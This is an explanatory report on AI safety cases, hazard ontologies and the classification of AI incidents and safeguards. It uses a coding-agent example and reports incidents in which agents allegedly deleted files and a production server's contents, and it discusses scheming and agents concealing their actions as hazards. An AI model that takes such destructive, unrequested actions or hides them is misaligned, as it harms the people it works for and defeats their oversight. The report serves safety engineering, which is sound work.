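# Machine-readable hazard ontologies and AI safety cases

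## What is an AI safety case, and what could a machine check in it?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The developer usually writes it before a major decision, such as whether to deploy the system. An independent reviewer examines it, and then a regulator or a board of directors decides. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes this sequence for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time.

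The argument consists of claims. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement about the system that is either true or false. "The model is safe" barely meets that definition. Buhl and colleagues sketch a more precise claim, that the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year. Evidence is whatever the developer offers to support a claim, such as a test result, an analysis, a record or an expert's judgement.

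A safety case depends as much on the setting where a system is used as on the system itself. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a case arguing that scheming by its model, meaning the covert pursuit of aims its developers do not share, could not cause severe harm inside Google. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to reuse that case for a fictional robotics company. They made little progress because the case relied on Google's own oversight of the model, which a customer who buys the model does not get.

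According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957, and the railways followed after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment of the late 1980s. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) reports that aviation's software guidelines instead list the evidence a manufacturer must produce (71 objectives for the most critical software), and that only the 2011 revision mentions an explicit argument as one way to justify departing from them.

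Early nuclear safety cases were narratives about the design. In the late 1970s, British engineers had to assess a reactor whose emergency shutdown depended on computers. They found no good way to fit the computers into the narrative, so they began to require an argument connecting the evidence to the safety goals. They still wrote these arguments in prose, and in 1995 reviewers were annotating and cross-referencing industrial safety cases to find the argument in them. Frustration with this led to diagram notations such as Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which put claims and evidence in separate boxes with links between them. A program can process those boxes and links.

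AI developers took up safety cases in the 2020s, so far mostly as an ambition. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls them an "aspirational north star".

### A coding agent with two hazards

Take a company that gives an AI coding agent access to its systems. The agent reads and edits source code, runs commands, and can reach the servers where the company keeps its data. Employees type requests in plain English and the agent carries them out. Two things that could go wrong:

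- H1: the agent deletes or alters data that nobody asked it to change.
- H2: the agent helps a user write malware.

Incidents of H1 have already been reported. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, from September 2026, concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which allegedly destroyed a developer's work. The headline of SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the cause. A junction is a folder that points to another folder, so a delete command aimed at one place can empty a different one. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described a similar incident at a company, where an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season. Developers recognise the problem too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the safety document for one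 of its coding models, has a section headed "Avoid data-destructive actions".

Safety engineers distinguish between several terms that people often use interchangeably. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) follows ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of safety standards, which defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. (The word "hazard" can cover both the condition and the event, as it does in H1 and H2.) The agent's ability to run a delete command is a useful capability. Deleting the wrong folder is the hazard. The harm is that the company cannot bill its customers or has to redo a month's work, and the risk combines how likely that is with how bad it would be.

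A safeguard is a measure that prevents, detects or reduces a hazard or its effects; standards call it a control. The company has three:

- Limited permissions, so that the agent can write only to certain places.
- Human confirmation of destructive commands.
- Training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes permissions and confirmation as separate layers in the Codex agent. A sandbox mode determines what the agent can technically do, such as where it can write and whether it can reach the network, and an approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. OpenAI's 2025 *Codex system card* reports that an early version of the agent refused 97% of malware requests in a large synthetic test and 98% in a set compiled by the company's policy experts.

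Permissions and confirmation guard mainly against H1, and refusal training mainly against H2. If an agent gives a user the malware they asked for, it has made no unrequested change to anyone's files, so there may be nothing for a person to confirm. The division isn't strict, because cutting off the agent's network access also stops it from launching an attack itself.

### The same hazard as taxonomy, schema and ontology

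The company has to write H1 down somewhere, and the form it picks limits what software can later do with the entry.

In a taxonomy, a set of categories usually arranged in a hierarchy, H1 is an address:

AI hazards → harmful actions by an agent → damage to data → unrequested deletion or alteration

That is enough for counting and sorting, and it lets two companies that use the same taxonomy find out whether they worry about the same hazards. The address doesn't show what the company has done about H1.

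A schema is a fixed set of fields, with permitted values, that every record must follow. The same hazard becomes a filled-in form:

| Field | Permitted values | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | H and a number | H1 |
| Description | free text | Agent deletes or alters data that nobody asked it to change |
| Origin | agent's action, user's request, outside attack | agent's action |
| Harm | data loss, service outage, injury, crime against third parties | data loss |
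| Severity | low, medium, high | high |
| Safeguards | names from the safeguard list | limited permissions; human confirmation |

A program can now reject a record that leaves the severity blank or names a safeguard the company does not have, but it still treats "limited permissions" as text, without interpreting its meaning.

An ontology is a formal description of categories and the relations between them, from which software can draw inferences. In plain English, the part of it that bears on H1 might run:

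- An unrequested data change is a kind of write operation.
- Every write operation needs write access to the place where the data sit.
- Under the company's permissions, the agent has no write access to the archive folder.

A reasoner, a program that derives what follows from an ontology, can infer that H1 cannot occur in the archive folder, even though nobody entered that statement. If someone then records that the agent altered an archived file on Tuesday, the reasoner detects a contradiction, but it cannot identify which statement is wrong. An administrator may have widened the permissions, or the limit may have covered one path to the folder while the agent took another. Checking the records against the schema alone would not reveal the contradiction, because the hazard record and the incident record would both pass.

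### Four meanings of "checkable"

Checking a safety case by machine could mean several very different things. The machine might check whether the document is well formed, whether every required link is present, whether the conclusion follows from the premises, or whether the premises are true.

Suppose the company writes a small safety case for its agent. The top claim is that the agent is acceptably safe to use on the company's systems. Two claims support it, one that H1 is adequately controlled and the other that H2 is. The evidence for these two claims is the permission settings, a log of tests in which the agent tried to run destructive commands, and the results of a refusal test.

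A machine can check that a safety case file is well formed, meaning that every element has a label, no element appears twice, and no test log sits where the format requires a claim. A compiler checks a computer program in much the same way. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), which uses language models to review safety cases, has the model list every labelled element and then report structural errors. The same instructions also cover elements that lack supporting evidence, which involves checking the links between elements. The two kinds of check are often combined like this.

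To check links, a program needs a rule about what must connect to what. If every claim must lead to evidence and the company forgot to attach the refusal test, the program will find the H2 claim with nothing under it. Existing tools mostly work at this level. They check such things as whether claims lead to evidence, but offer limited help with what the evidence contains, according to *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), where a defeater is a recorded reason to doubt some part of a case. An empty report with the right title would satisfy the rule. This problem also arises without software. Habli and colleagues warn that safety cases can decay into a paper exercise, and point to the official review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006.

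A safety case also depends on its reasoning. Barrett and colleagues count an argument as logically valid if its steps hold under every interpretation of the terms, and as sound if the steps are also so well justified that one can accept them as true. The H1 branch argues that the agent will never change data that nobody asked it to change, because it cannot write to the production server and a person must confirm any command that deletes or alters data elsewhere. This conclusion does not follow, because the person might confirm a bad command. It would follow if we added the premise that reviewers approve only changes that somebody requested, but nobody should believe that premise, because a tired engineer who has to confirm forty commands in an afternoon may click "yes" without checking them.

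The exercise is valuable mainly because it exposes that premise. In *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, Rushby (2013) argued that evaluating the reasoning in a safety case can and should largely become calculation, with reviewers able to remove an assumption and see where the proof fails. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) takes a similar approach. It translates safety cases, including one for the drone autopilot ArduCopter, into a logic programming language. One property it defines is whether the top claim can be "indisputably deduced" from the arguments and evidence.

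Most safety arguments are inductive: the premises strongly support the conclusion but don't guarantee it. Rushby's 2015 report found no generally accepted way to measure how strong such an argument is. A machine can test validity only after somebody has rewritten the argument so that all the doubt is in the premises. Barrett and colleagues did not expect their draft case for the robotics company to be valid yet. The strongest result they thought available was that the top claim follows if the assumptions hold, the side claims are met, the defeaters are dealt with and the evidence is satisfactory.

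Checking the logic does not show that the premises are true. Rushby illustrated this with a formally correct, machine-checked proof of the existence of God, which most readers would respond to by examining its assumptions. For premises that are hard to formalize, he suggested a proof rule equivalent to "because an expert says so", with the expert's reasons attached as a comment. The list of hazards would also rest on such a rule, and he suspected that it would be much harder to show that the list is complete than to show that its entries are correct.

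A script can compare the agent's live permission settings with those stated in the safety case, or check that a claimed refusal rate of 97% matches the number in the results file. But comparing files cannot show whether the test prompts resemble what a malicious employee would type, because that depends on how such employees behave. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was unsure how much structure suits AI safety cases, and expected the most crucial details to rest on scientific debate about experiments, however the case is laid out.

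### Software checks and outside audits

A program can check only the records it receives. If the company reports in its file that the agent asked for confirmation in all 500 destructive-command tests, a program can check that the number is present and matches the number elsewhere in the file. An outside auditor with access to the evidence can read the logs, rerun some of the tests on the same model, and ask the engineer in charge which tests are missing from the file.

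Lee and colleagues combine the two in a "validator", a tool that government bodies or accredited third parties would use to examine submitted safety cases. Its tasks include checking completeness and consistency, which requires only the file, and verifying that the evidence is authentic, which requires much more access. Assessors can have that access without the case being published. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviewed six British industries in which independent assessors typically examine and challenge the case, which usually stays confidential. For AI, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes how four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) assess its models and safeguards in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises.

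A machine-readable safety case could save an auditor who already has access from having to extract the argument from the prose before questioning it, as those reviewers had to in 1995, but it doesn't give access to anyone who lacks it.

### The proposal

The proposal is to tie the safety case to a formal, machine-readable description of hazards, by a rule that runs in both directions. Each claim should hang on an identified hazard record, and each hazard record should lead to a claim. Write C for the set of claims in the case, H for the set of hazard records, and A(c, h) for "claim c states, or helps to show, that hazard h is adequately controlled". The rule is then:

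- for every c in C there is some h in H such that A(c, h);
- for every h in H there is some c in C such that A(c, h).

Parts of this proposal are old. Engineers have long used hazard logs to track which hazards still need attention. Rushby described the top level of a safety case as an enumeration over hazards, and Feakins and colleagues build a GSN argument for a frontier model by starting from two hazardous events. The proposal moves the hazards out of the document and into an ontology, where each has its own identifier and relations to safeguards and evidence. Software can then retest both halves of the rule whenever the case or the hazard list changes.

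For the coding agent, the record for H1 is linked to a claim about permissions and confirmation, and the record for H2 to a claim about refusal. If an engineer adds a claim that the agent's code meets the company's style guide, the software flags it because it isn't linked to a hazard record. Someone then has to decide whether a hazard is missing from the list or the claim doesn't belong in the safety case. If a colleague adds a hazard record for leaked passwords without a corresponding claim, the case fails the check until someone supplies an argument or withdraws the record.

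## How are AI hazards and incidents classified, and do the classifications agree?

A company that ties its safety case to a list of hazards can start with those its engineers have seen or can imagine. For the rest, it can draw on two kinds of public collection. Incident databases gather reports of harm or near-harm involving AI systems, and risk repositories gather potential AI risks described in published frameworks, whether or not they have occurred. These collections often classify the same events differently, so the company can't simply adopt their categories.

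### The incident databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened in November 2020. Contributors send in links, mostly to news articles, and human editors group the articles into numbered incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the database.

At first the editors accepted only events in which harm had happened or nearly happened. Within two years their review queue had filled up with reports that did not qualify, so McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, proposed three categories:

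- An incident is an alleged event of harm or near-harm that involves an AI system.
- An issue is an alleged harm by an AI system that has not happened yet, or that nobody has detected yet.
- A variant is an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as an incident already in the database.

The proposal's example is facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints. The editors had received at least nine reports that security forces were using it on Palestinians, but no report of it misidentifying a specific person. Under the proposal, these reports would be classified as an issue. The first documented misidentification would be an incident, and later ones by the same system would be variants, numbered after a dot (AIID:900.3 would be the third variant of incident 900).

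If a colleague stops the coding agent's delete command at the last second, the event is classified as an incident, because near-harm counts. The possibility that the agent will follow a junction into the wrong folder is classified as an issue.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) defines incidents narrowly, requiring a sudden event that becomes public (quoted in Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025, *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*). But it also collects controversies, including smog from the gas turbines at an xAI data centre. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) objects that the smog isn't an AI incident because no AI application caused it. That is a reasonable reading, but MIT's risk taxonomy has an environmental harm category that explicitly covers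 data centres.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor that uses language models to classify entries. The OECD defines an incident as an event or circumstance where an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, and a hazard as one that could plausibly lead to an incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that the AIID's editors plan to bring their "issues" into line with these "hazards". However, an entry in the monitor is something that news outlets reported, whereas H1 in the company's records (unrequested changes to data) is a kind of event that may happen many times or never. In February 2025 the OECD published *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, which is meant to get countries to record incidents in a common form.

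When Mengesha and colleagues looked, the monitor held 5,312 hazards and 9,218 incidents, about six times as many incidents as the AIID. They think the two draw on largely overlapping sources. Part of the gap arises because the monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a follow-up story a month later can count as a second incident.

Human editors also struggle to count incidents. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care and the government resigned. Paeth and colleagues could not establish when the algorithm's harm began or ended, or whether to count one incident or one per family. The AIID counts it as one incident. Such choices can change the totals by more than any trend does. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for chatbots that encouraged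 self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 12 matching entries for 2025. They estimated that these entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because a few summarised statements about large numbers of users.

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is modelled on the catalogues that security engineers keep of software flaws. It separates vulnerabilities, which are general weaknesses, from reports, which are concrete examples of them. It is small: Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, found 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports. But it is the closest of the four to what a safety case tool would want, because it has a schema in JSON, a text format of named fields that programs can read. One report, abridged and with simplified field names, looks like this:

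```json
{
  "id": "AVID-2025-R0002",
  "description": "Geopolitical bias in sentiment analysis for neutral phrases",
  "risk_domain": ["Ethics"],
  "subcategory": ["E0100: Bias/Discrimination", "E0101: Group Fairness"],
  "lifecycle_stage": ["L06: Deployment"]
}
```

The report concerns a model that rates text as positive or negative. Its rating of the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" depended on the country. AVID's taxonomy has an effect view for auditors, with the domains security, ethics and performance, and a lifecycle view for developers, with six stages from business understanding to deployment. The report is labelled L06, the deployment stage. A program can check that this is a permitted label but not that it is the right one, and it may be wrong, since the bias presumably entered the model during training. Krawczyk and colleagues describe AVID as not covering deployment,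 although its lifecycle view includes that stage.

Merging the databases would lose most of their contents. Agarwal and Nene listed 26 fields that a good incident record should have, not counting details about the submitter. By their comparison, AIAAIC and the AIID share only five of these: identifier, title, date, deployer and developer. Both lack six others, including severity, cause and harm to property, the three an engineer would look up first for H1.

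### Two taxonomies for the AI Incident Database

The AIID lets other organisations add such information on top of its basic fields. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, contributed a taxonomy of harm. To count as AI harm, an event needs all four of these elements:

- an entity that experienced the harm
- a harmful event or issue
- an AI system
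- a direct link between that system's behaviour and the harm.

Annotators then record whether the harm is tangible (an observable injury, loss or damage) or intangible (usually harm that can't be observed directly and depends on social norms). They assign it a category, such as physical health, human rights or financial loss, and record whether it occurred, was a near miss or might still occur. They also add details such as the sector, location and date.

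The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) is about causes. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, describe its three linked parts:

- The goal is what the system was for, such as translation or face recognition.
- The method is how it worked, such as a transformer neural network.
- The failure cause is the technical reason it went wrong, such as concept drift, where the world changes after the developers have trained the model.

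Each label also comes with the passage in the news report that supports it, the annotator's comments, and a marking of "known" or "potential".

Press reports seldom explain technical causes, so annotators have to infer them. They identify the system's goal from the report, then infer its likely method from their own expertise and earlier incidents with the same goal. They infer the likely cause of the failure in the same way, using the method as well. This is a sensible way to use scarce information, but a guess about one translation system can become a reason to make the same guess about the next.

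In the 2022 pilot, machine learning and AI safety specialists labelled 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time. They marked 48.68% of the labels as known and 51.32% as potential. An average incident had 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes, or about 7.4 labels in total. About 3.8 of these were potential, roughly the same as the number of failure causes. The published figures don't show which labels were potential, but Pittaras and McGregor say outsiders nearly always know the goal and seldom know the exact cause.

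GMF also doesn't fit incidents in which the technology worked as designed, such as a deliberate deepfake. Of the more than 750 incidents in the database in 2024, only 214 had CSET labels and 188 had GMF labels.

### MIT's AI Risk Repository

A database built from events can't contain hazards that no one has yet experienced or noticed. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) instead built *The AI Risk Repository* from documents that propose a general classification of AI risks. Their searches and contacts with experts turned up 17,288 articles. They used software to rank the articles by likely relevance, screened 7,945, read 91 in full and kept 43. One of four key papers they already knew about was still several thousand places down the queue when they were otherwise ready to stop screening, so they switched to a different ranking model, which put it among the first two.

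*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects every risk category from a growing set of frameworks, keeping the original wording. The version published in March 2026 has 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

The researchers sorted the risks using "best fit framework synthesis", which means taking the most suitable existing taxonomy, trying to place every item in it, changing the categories to fit the items left over, and repeating until the categories stop changing. They did this twice, because some documents classified how risks arise and others classified what goes wrong.

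The causal taxonomy grew out of a 2016 paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy on pathways to dangerous AI. It has three fields:

- Entity: did a human or an AI system cause the risk?
- Intent: was the outcome an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal?
- Timing: did it occur before or after deployment?

Each field also has the value "other", for risks whose source was unclear or named several possibilities.

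The domain taxonomy is adapted from a 2022 taxonomy that sorted language model risks into six areas. Risks about system failures, security flaws and competition between developers did not fit those areas, and the adapted version has seven domains with 24 subdomains. The shares below come from the 2025 edition, which had 1,612 risks from 65 documents.

| Domain | Example of a subdomain | Share of risks | Share of documents |
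|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Exposure to toxic content | 15% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | Leaking sensitive information | 12% | 68% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information | 4% | 46% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Cyberattacks and weapons | 16% | 71% |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use | 7% | 49% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | Competitive dynamics | 19% | 76% |
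| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Lack of capability or robustness | 26% | 75% |

These numbers measure how often authors write about a risk, not how often it happens. They are also evidence of how little the authors agree. The average document covered 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the most thorough covered 19. Only eight of the 65 documents explicitly defined "risk", and their definitions differed.

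Some items in the repository aren't hazards in the sense a safety case needs. For example, "Governance failure" has its own subdomain, but a company can't write a claim that its coding agent adequately controls governance failure.

Smaller inconsistencies can cause errors in software that relies on the taxonomy. In the 2025 paper, subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and 4.3 is fraud. On the current website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the two numbers are swapped. A program that matches records by number would pair H2, helping a user to write malware, with phone scams. The AI Incident Database describes the taxonomy as having 23 categories, while a large Chinese dataset that uses it gives 25.

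### One incident in three schemes

Take the 48,000 files that Claude Code allegedly deleted by mishandling Windows junctions, a case of H1. An annotator who worked from the press reports might fill in the three schemes like this:

| Scheme | Labels |
|---|---|
| CSET | Harmed entity: the developer. Type: tangible. Category: financial loss. Status: occurred |
| GMF | Goal: writing software (known). Method: large language model (known). Failure cause: misread file structure (potential) |
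| MIT | Entity: AI. Intent: unintentional. Timing: post-deployment. Subdomain: lack of capability or robustness |

These labels are compatible, but each scheme would group the incident with different ones. If a criminal had got the agent to write malware and used it to wipe the same 48,000 files (H2), the CSET labels would hardly change, because the developer's loss would be the same. The MIT labels would become "human", "intentional" and "cyberattacks". A GMF annotator might find no technical failure to record, because the malware worked. So a company can't use the CSET labels alone to find out how often agents destroy data by mistake, or the MIT labels to find the total cost of lost data.

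Even within MIT's taxonomy, the incident can be classified in more than one way. Besides "lack of capability", there is a subdomain for AI that acts in conflict with human goals, "especially the goals of designers or users", and losing 48,000 files would usually conflict with a developer's goals. MIT's coders must pick the single most relevant subdomain, but which one fits better depends on why the agent issued the command, which a reporter can't see. "Entity" is arguable too, because improper use of an AI system counts as a human cause, and somebody gave the agent permission to delete things.

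Missing facts also lead to different classifications. If the developer had a backup, a CSET annotator might record a near miss. Li and colleagues, who labelled 499 generative AI incidents, assumed the worst case whenever they could not tell whether harm had occurred. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as if the advice had been wrong.

None of the labels in the table covers permissions or confirmation, the safeguards that should have stopped the deletion. MIT catalogues these safeguards separately as mitigations.

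### How consistently people and models apply the labels

Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 incident reports and mark each as caused by a human or by an AI system. They agree on 80. But if each of them had simply tossed a coin, they would have agreed on about 50. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. Here κ = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, so the reviewers achieved 60% of the possible improvement over chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means worse. By a common convention, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect".

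The correction for chance matters most for rare labels. Suppose each reviewer applies the label "AI conceals its actions" to 5 of the 100 incidents, and only 2 of their choices overlap. They agree on 94 incidents, the 2 they both labelled and the 92 that neither did. Chance alone would give an agreement of 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, so kappa is only about 0.37.

Several recent projects have published such figures. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) had pairs of experts label 2,285 incidents by cause, domain and EU AI Act risk level. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers and eight language models classified 10 incidents from the AIID. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) sorts organisations' responses to incidents into 32 subcategories. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) covers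 the work tasks that AI was doing when something went wrong.

| Source | What they labelled | Kappa between people | Kappa between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Cause, domain, risk level | 0.74 | not given |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Severity of harm | 0.31 (weighted) | several models above 0.31 |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | EU risk level | 0.56 (weighted) | below 0 for four of eight models at first |
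| *When AI Fails, What's Next?* | Responses to incidents | 0.76 | 0.84 and 0.88 |
| *The Quiet Path* | Work tasks | 0.89 | 0.76, then 0.97 |

(A weighted kappa is for ordered categories. It treats "low" against "high" as a worse disagreement than "low" against "medium".)

Most of the high figures probably overstate how well the labels work. Zhang's experts were correcting labels that a language model had already suggested, which tends to push two people towards the same answer. The 0.97 in *The Quiet Path* was measured after the instructions to the model were improved and it was retested on the same 100 incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also clarified its instructions and retested on the same incidents, in this case 10. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then matched or beat the human baseline on all five taxonomies in the study, and the initiative plans to hold back new incidents for its next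 test. An average can also hide a label with very low agreement. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, the two annotators reached only 0.17 on "Conflict of Interest Protections".

The low agreement on severity is more worrying for a safety case, even though it comes from only 10 incidents. The company's hazard record has a severity field, and software will accept either "low" or "high" as a valid entry. If two trained reviewers with the same reports and instructions reach an agreement of only 0.31, the entry depends heavily on who filled it in.

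Other work also finds that harm is hard to label. For *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three researchers tagged five AI security incidents. On average, the coders being compared shared 71% of the tags that any of them used. They disagreed most about harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background than the third. With ChatGPT, the overlap fell to about 55%. CSET refined its definitions and examples over several rounds, which reduced the variation between annotators but did not eliminate it. Paeth and colleagues attribute part of the remaining variation to the annotators' different cultural and personal experiences.

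One practical response to disagreement is to record it. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) tests a well-known list of security risks against 6,639 incidents. Three language models label each incident independently, and incidents without an agreed label go into a separate tier. Hazard records could mark disputed labels in a similar way, so that auditors know which to check first.

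The MIT repository has no agreement figure for its own labels, because a single reviewer coded each risk and consulted the team where necessary.

### What the news leaves out

RiskNet is the largest attempt so far to collect incidents automatically. Zhang and colleagues began with 683 million records, nearly all of them news articles in English or Chinese. Keyword filters reduced these to 5.35 million items about AI, and a language model picked out 777,100 that described a risk. Of these, 264,776 reported a specific event, with an actor, an AI system and a time or place; the rest were commentary and debate.

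The team then grouped reports of the same event. A trained classifier compared pairs of reports, and a report could join a group only if it matched every report already in it. A looser rule, which grouped A with C if both matched B, put more than 260,000 reports into a single "incident". The strict rule produced 54,386 incidents, which is probably too many, since in a test it produced 476 groups from 351 known incidents.

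A fine-tuned language model then labelled all of them with MIT's categories. The next table compares the result with the repository. RiskNet's published list includes only the six most frequent subdomains, so each of the others must be below 5.92%.

| Subdomain | Share of risks in the repository (2025) | Share of incidents in RiskNet |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of capability or robustness | 9% | 19.78% |
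| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 5% | 18.16% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 5% | 11.75% |
| False or misleading information | 3% | 11.08% |
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 7% | 9.09% |
| Compromise of privacy | 5% | 5.92% |
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals | 7% | below 5.92% |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 4% | below 5.92% |
| Multi-agent risks | 3% | below 5.92% |

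Safety cases for frontier models mostly address the hazards at the bottom. Almost half of the documents in the repository discuss AI that pursues its own goals. Such AI may in fact cause few incidents, but the data can't establish that.

The labelling model is weakest on rare categories. Its F1 score, which falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms, was 0.58 for subdomains when the team pooled all the labels, but only 0.37 when they gave each subdomain equal weight. The mix of sources also matters, because about two thirds of the event reports came from a single commercial collection of negative Chinese news about AI.

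An incident also has to get into the news to begin with. Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel with six filters. Imagine that the company's agent deletes a month of billing records:

1. Somebody has to notice that the records are gone.
2. They have to realise that the agent did it, and not a colleague or a failing disk.
3. They have to write it down.
4. The account has to reach someone willing to report it.
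5. A database has to pick up the report.
6. The event has to fit that database's definition.

If half of all incidents got through each filter, fewer than 2 in 100 would reach the database, but the odds vary widely between incidents. A chatbot that shocks an English-speaking user and goes viral will almost certainly be included, while a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably won't be. Harm that builds up slowly is also likely to be missing, as Li and colleagues point out, because both the AIID and AIAAIC define an incident as a single event. Deepfakes are highly visible, and systems that generate images, voices or video account for around half of reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*.

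Nearly every filter tends to exclude hazards specific to frontier models. An agent that conceals its actions is by definition hard to detect. The developer's own staff are best placed to notice, but they may not want to tell a journalist. New laws will produce better records but will not necessarily make them public. California's frontier AI law requires a handful of developers to report catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss-of-control events, and New York's will do the same from 2027, but neither requires anyone to publish the reports. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office, again with no duty to make the reports public.

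The company can therefore find incidents that resemble H1 and learn from them, including the detail about junctions. If it adds a hazard such as "the agent hides its actions from the person who reviews them", it will find plenty of descriptions in the repository but few cases in the incident databases for estimating how often it happens, so most of the evidence for that part of the safety case will have to come from tests.

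## How are safeguards and evidence classified?

The company's record for H1 lists limited permissions and human confirmation as safeguards, and its safety case needs evidence that they work. Software can compare these entries with other companies' only if everyone describes safeguards and evidence the same way. Large catalogues of safeguards already exist, and one is fully machine-readable. A recent taxonomy and a reporting checklist cover evidence, but an auditor would need more detail than either requires to interpret a test result.

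### MIT's catalogue of mitigations

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), from the team behind MIT's risk repository, presents a database of 831 safeguards, or mitigations, drawn from 13 documents. These include government guidance, academic reports and a Californian bill that never became law. People extracted the mitigations because language models sometimes invented, merged or omitted them. The draft taxonomy has four categories and 23 subcategories.

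| Category | Example of a subcategory | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | Whistleblower reporting and protection | 248 |
| Technical and security | Model alignment | 101 |
| Operational process | Testing and auditing | 295 |
| Transparency and accountability | Incident reporting | 171 |
| Unclassified | (for example, "avoiding hype") | 16 |

A safety case must link each safeguard to the hazard it addresses. The researchers tried grouping mitigations by risk, but more of them fitted a structure based on the AI lifecycle and on whether a measure is technical or organisational. Only seven of the 13 documents explicitly link their mitigations to risks. Each database entry has an identifier, a name and a description, so a program can't use the database to look up safeguards against H1. It also can't identify effective safeguards, because the researchers did not assess whether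 any mitigation works.

The company would also struggle to classify its own safeguards. "Access management" covers who may use an AI system and for what purposes, not which folders the system can write to, so limited permissions fit better under "model safety engineering", which includes safeguards that constrain a model's behaviour. Refusal training could go there too, or under "model alignment". Human confirmation has no obvious place. The governance category mentions human oversight, but its subcategories cover such things as boards, risk management and whistleblowers.

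Testing and auditing is the largest subcategory, with 127 entries. In a safety case, though, a refusal test is evidence that refusal training works, and running it doesn't stop anyone from obtaining malware. If the company imported MIT's list as its safeguards, software would accept the test as a safeguard against H2.

### NIST's machine-readable controls

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls. The *Full Rev5 Control Reference* from FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for government use, lists 1,014 active controls and enhancements in 20 families. NIST publishes the catalogue in OSCAL (Open Security Controls Assessment Language), a format that gives each part of a control its own labelled field.

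NIST's *Annotated Example* goes through the entry for AC-1, which requires an organisation to have an access control policy and keep it up to date. In simplified form:

| Part of the entry | Content for AC-1 |
|---|---|
| Identifier | ac-1 |
| Title | Policy and Procedures |
| Parameters | who receives the policy, which level of the organisation it covers, who manages it, how often someone reviews it, which events trigger an extra review |
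| Statement | the requirement, in numbered items with slots for the parameters |
| Links | five related controls and six references |
| Guidance | an explanation of the requirement |
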